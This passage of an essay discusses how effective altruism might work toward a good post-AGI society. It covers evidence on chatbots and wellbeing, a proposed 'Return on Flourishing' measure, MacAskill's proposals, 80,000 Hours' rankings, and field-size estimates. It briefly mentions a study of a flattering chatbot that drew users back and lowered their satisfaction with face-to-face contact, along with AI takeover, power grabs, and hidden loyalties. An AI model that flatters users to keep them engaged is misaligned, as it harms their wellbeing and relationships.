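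The obvious danger is paternalism. A company could push users towards its own idea of a good life and describe this as care. Laukkonen and colleagues want users to authorise any such guidance, and want many institutions to share oversight. For example, one person could ask an assistant to help them study even when they felt like playing games, and another could choose an assistant that simply followed instructions. This protects autonomy, but people who most want flattery may choose a system that provides it.

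Tests of positive outcomes are only beginning to appear. The first ones assess models' moral reasoning, their even-handedness about politics, and how well their answers reflect several dimensions of human flourishing. These tests score what a model writes, so they can detect thoughtless advice about friendship but can't measure whether the model's users have more friends a year later.

Few studies follow chatbot users over time, and *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) found little research on whether chatbots cause changes in mental health or well-being. One randomised trial compared text and voice conversations but had no group that avoided chatbots, so it couldn't show whether using a chatbot was better than not using one. In another, people who used a more flattering chatbot for three weeks became less satisfied with face-to-face contact and were more likely to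 return to the chatbot. That is a reason to worry about flattery, but three weeks is too short to show what happens to friendships over a lifetime.

Ruan and colleagues propose a measure called Return on Flourishing, which would compare the well-being an AI system creates with its costs and with what would have happened without it. They would not let a gain in one area, such as income, hide a serious loss in another, such as relationships. Nobody has yet tested the measure in a field trial, and people would still have to agree on how to weigh its parts.

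Even much better studies of chatbots would be weak evidence about a post-AGI society. Today's users can close the program, talk to people who don't use it, and rely on institutions that humans still run. After AGI, people might depend on AI for their income, government and protection as well as conversation. Like the cash and lottery studies, chatbot research takes place in a world that still needs human workers. Developers can retrain a current model that behaves badly, but they may not be able to retrain a superintelligence. Chatbot studies can help improve products and reveal bad incentives early, but we can't use them to estimate F.

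### The field and its place in effective altruism

In October 2025 MacAskill argued that effective altruism should make a good transition to a post-AGI society one of its main missions. He called this a third way, because some people expected the movement to fade as AI safety became a separate field, and others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. He suggested that about 15% of its members should work mainly outside the traditional causes, rising to 30% or more over time, and that larger shares of the movement's teaching and online debate should go to topics such as AI character, digital minds and human power grabs.

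MacAskill thinks each new person could be especially valuable in these areas because AI safety already has fellowships, employers and sometimes very high salaries. But these areas have so few organisations to join that he expects most interested people to work elsewhere for now.

One reader objected that MacAskill's proposal gave too much weight to new ideas and too little to people already doing good, for example by raising money for effective charities or improving the lives of farmed animals. MacAskill replied that he wanted new ideas only because the old priorities might no longer be the best ones. Another reader, who works on gradual disempowerment, worried that an influx of effective altruists would bring a consequentialist outlook and a habit of thinking in terms of individuals, which could make it harder to notice how AI changes cultures and institutions. This reader would not want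 to double the number of people in these fields if all the newcomers leaned towards consequentialism.

Dai's more strategic concern was that people who build careers on solving these problems may become attached to their solutions and less willing to admit that the problems are too hard to solve without a long pause. To avoid this, the field would need to reward people for abandoning projects that don't work, and to say openly which problems might take decades.

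The movement's career advice has changed in a similar direction. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers with a large social impact, had ranked risks from AI first since 2016, but wrote mainly about systems with misaligned goals. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and put more emphasis on emerging problems such as the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment and s-risks. 80,000 Hours suggested that power grabs might deserve more attention from new people than AI takeover does, partly because so few people work on them, but said the problem might prove less pressing after further study.

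Fellowships are starting to train people for this work. Forethought has run a six-month research fellowship on space governance with three full-time scholars. A separate part-time programme was due to start its first groups of four to eight people on 31 August 2026. Participants were to discuss the "Better Futures" essays and related work for five weeks, then spend four weeks on a project of their own. These programmes are small, and it is too early to know whether their participants will find jobs in the field or produce useful research.

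One organiser who was raising money for another fellowship roughly estimated that 10 to 50 people were trying to make the long-term future good given survival, compared with about 1,000 in AI safety. The organiser had an interest in showing that the smaller field was neglected. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) uses a list of organisations to give a more careful estimate for AI safety of about 600 full-time-equivalent technical workers and 500 in other roles. A commenter thought this was probably far too low because dozens of organisations were missing.

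If the organiser's guess is right, AI safety has between 22 and 110 times as many people. But the ratio depends on how one classifies shared work. An auditor who looks for hidden loyalties might count towards AI safety, the prevention of autocracy, or both. A person who studies AI character could be trying both to prevent takeover and to improve the values of future systems.

Money may be less scarce than organisations able to use it. According to the summary of MacAskill's interview with Wiblin, effective giving grew by 40–50% in a year, to about $1.8 billion, though that total covers many causes. MacAskill also expects billions of dollars in new donations from AI company shareholders. Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition*, an appeal for funding, lists AI character, AI-enabled coups and next steps for "Better Futures" among its likely topics for 2026. Funding the first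 two would support work on both survival and flourishing.
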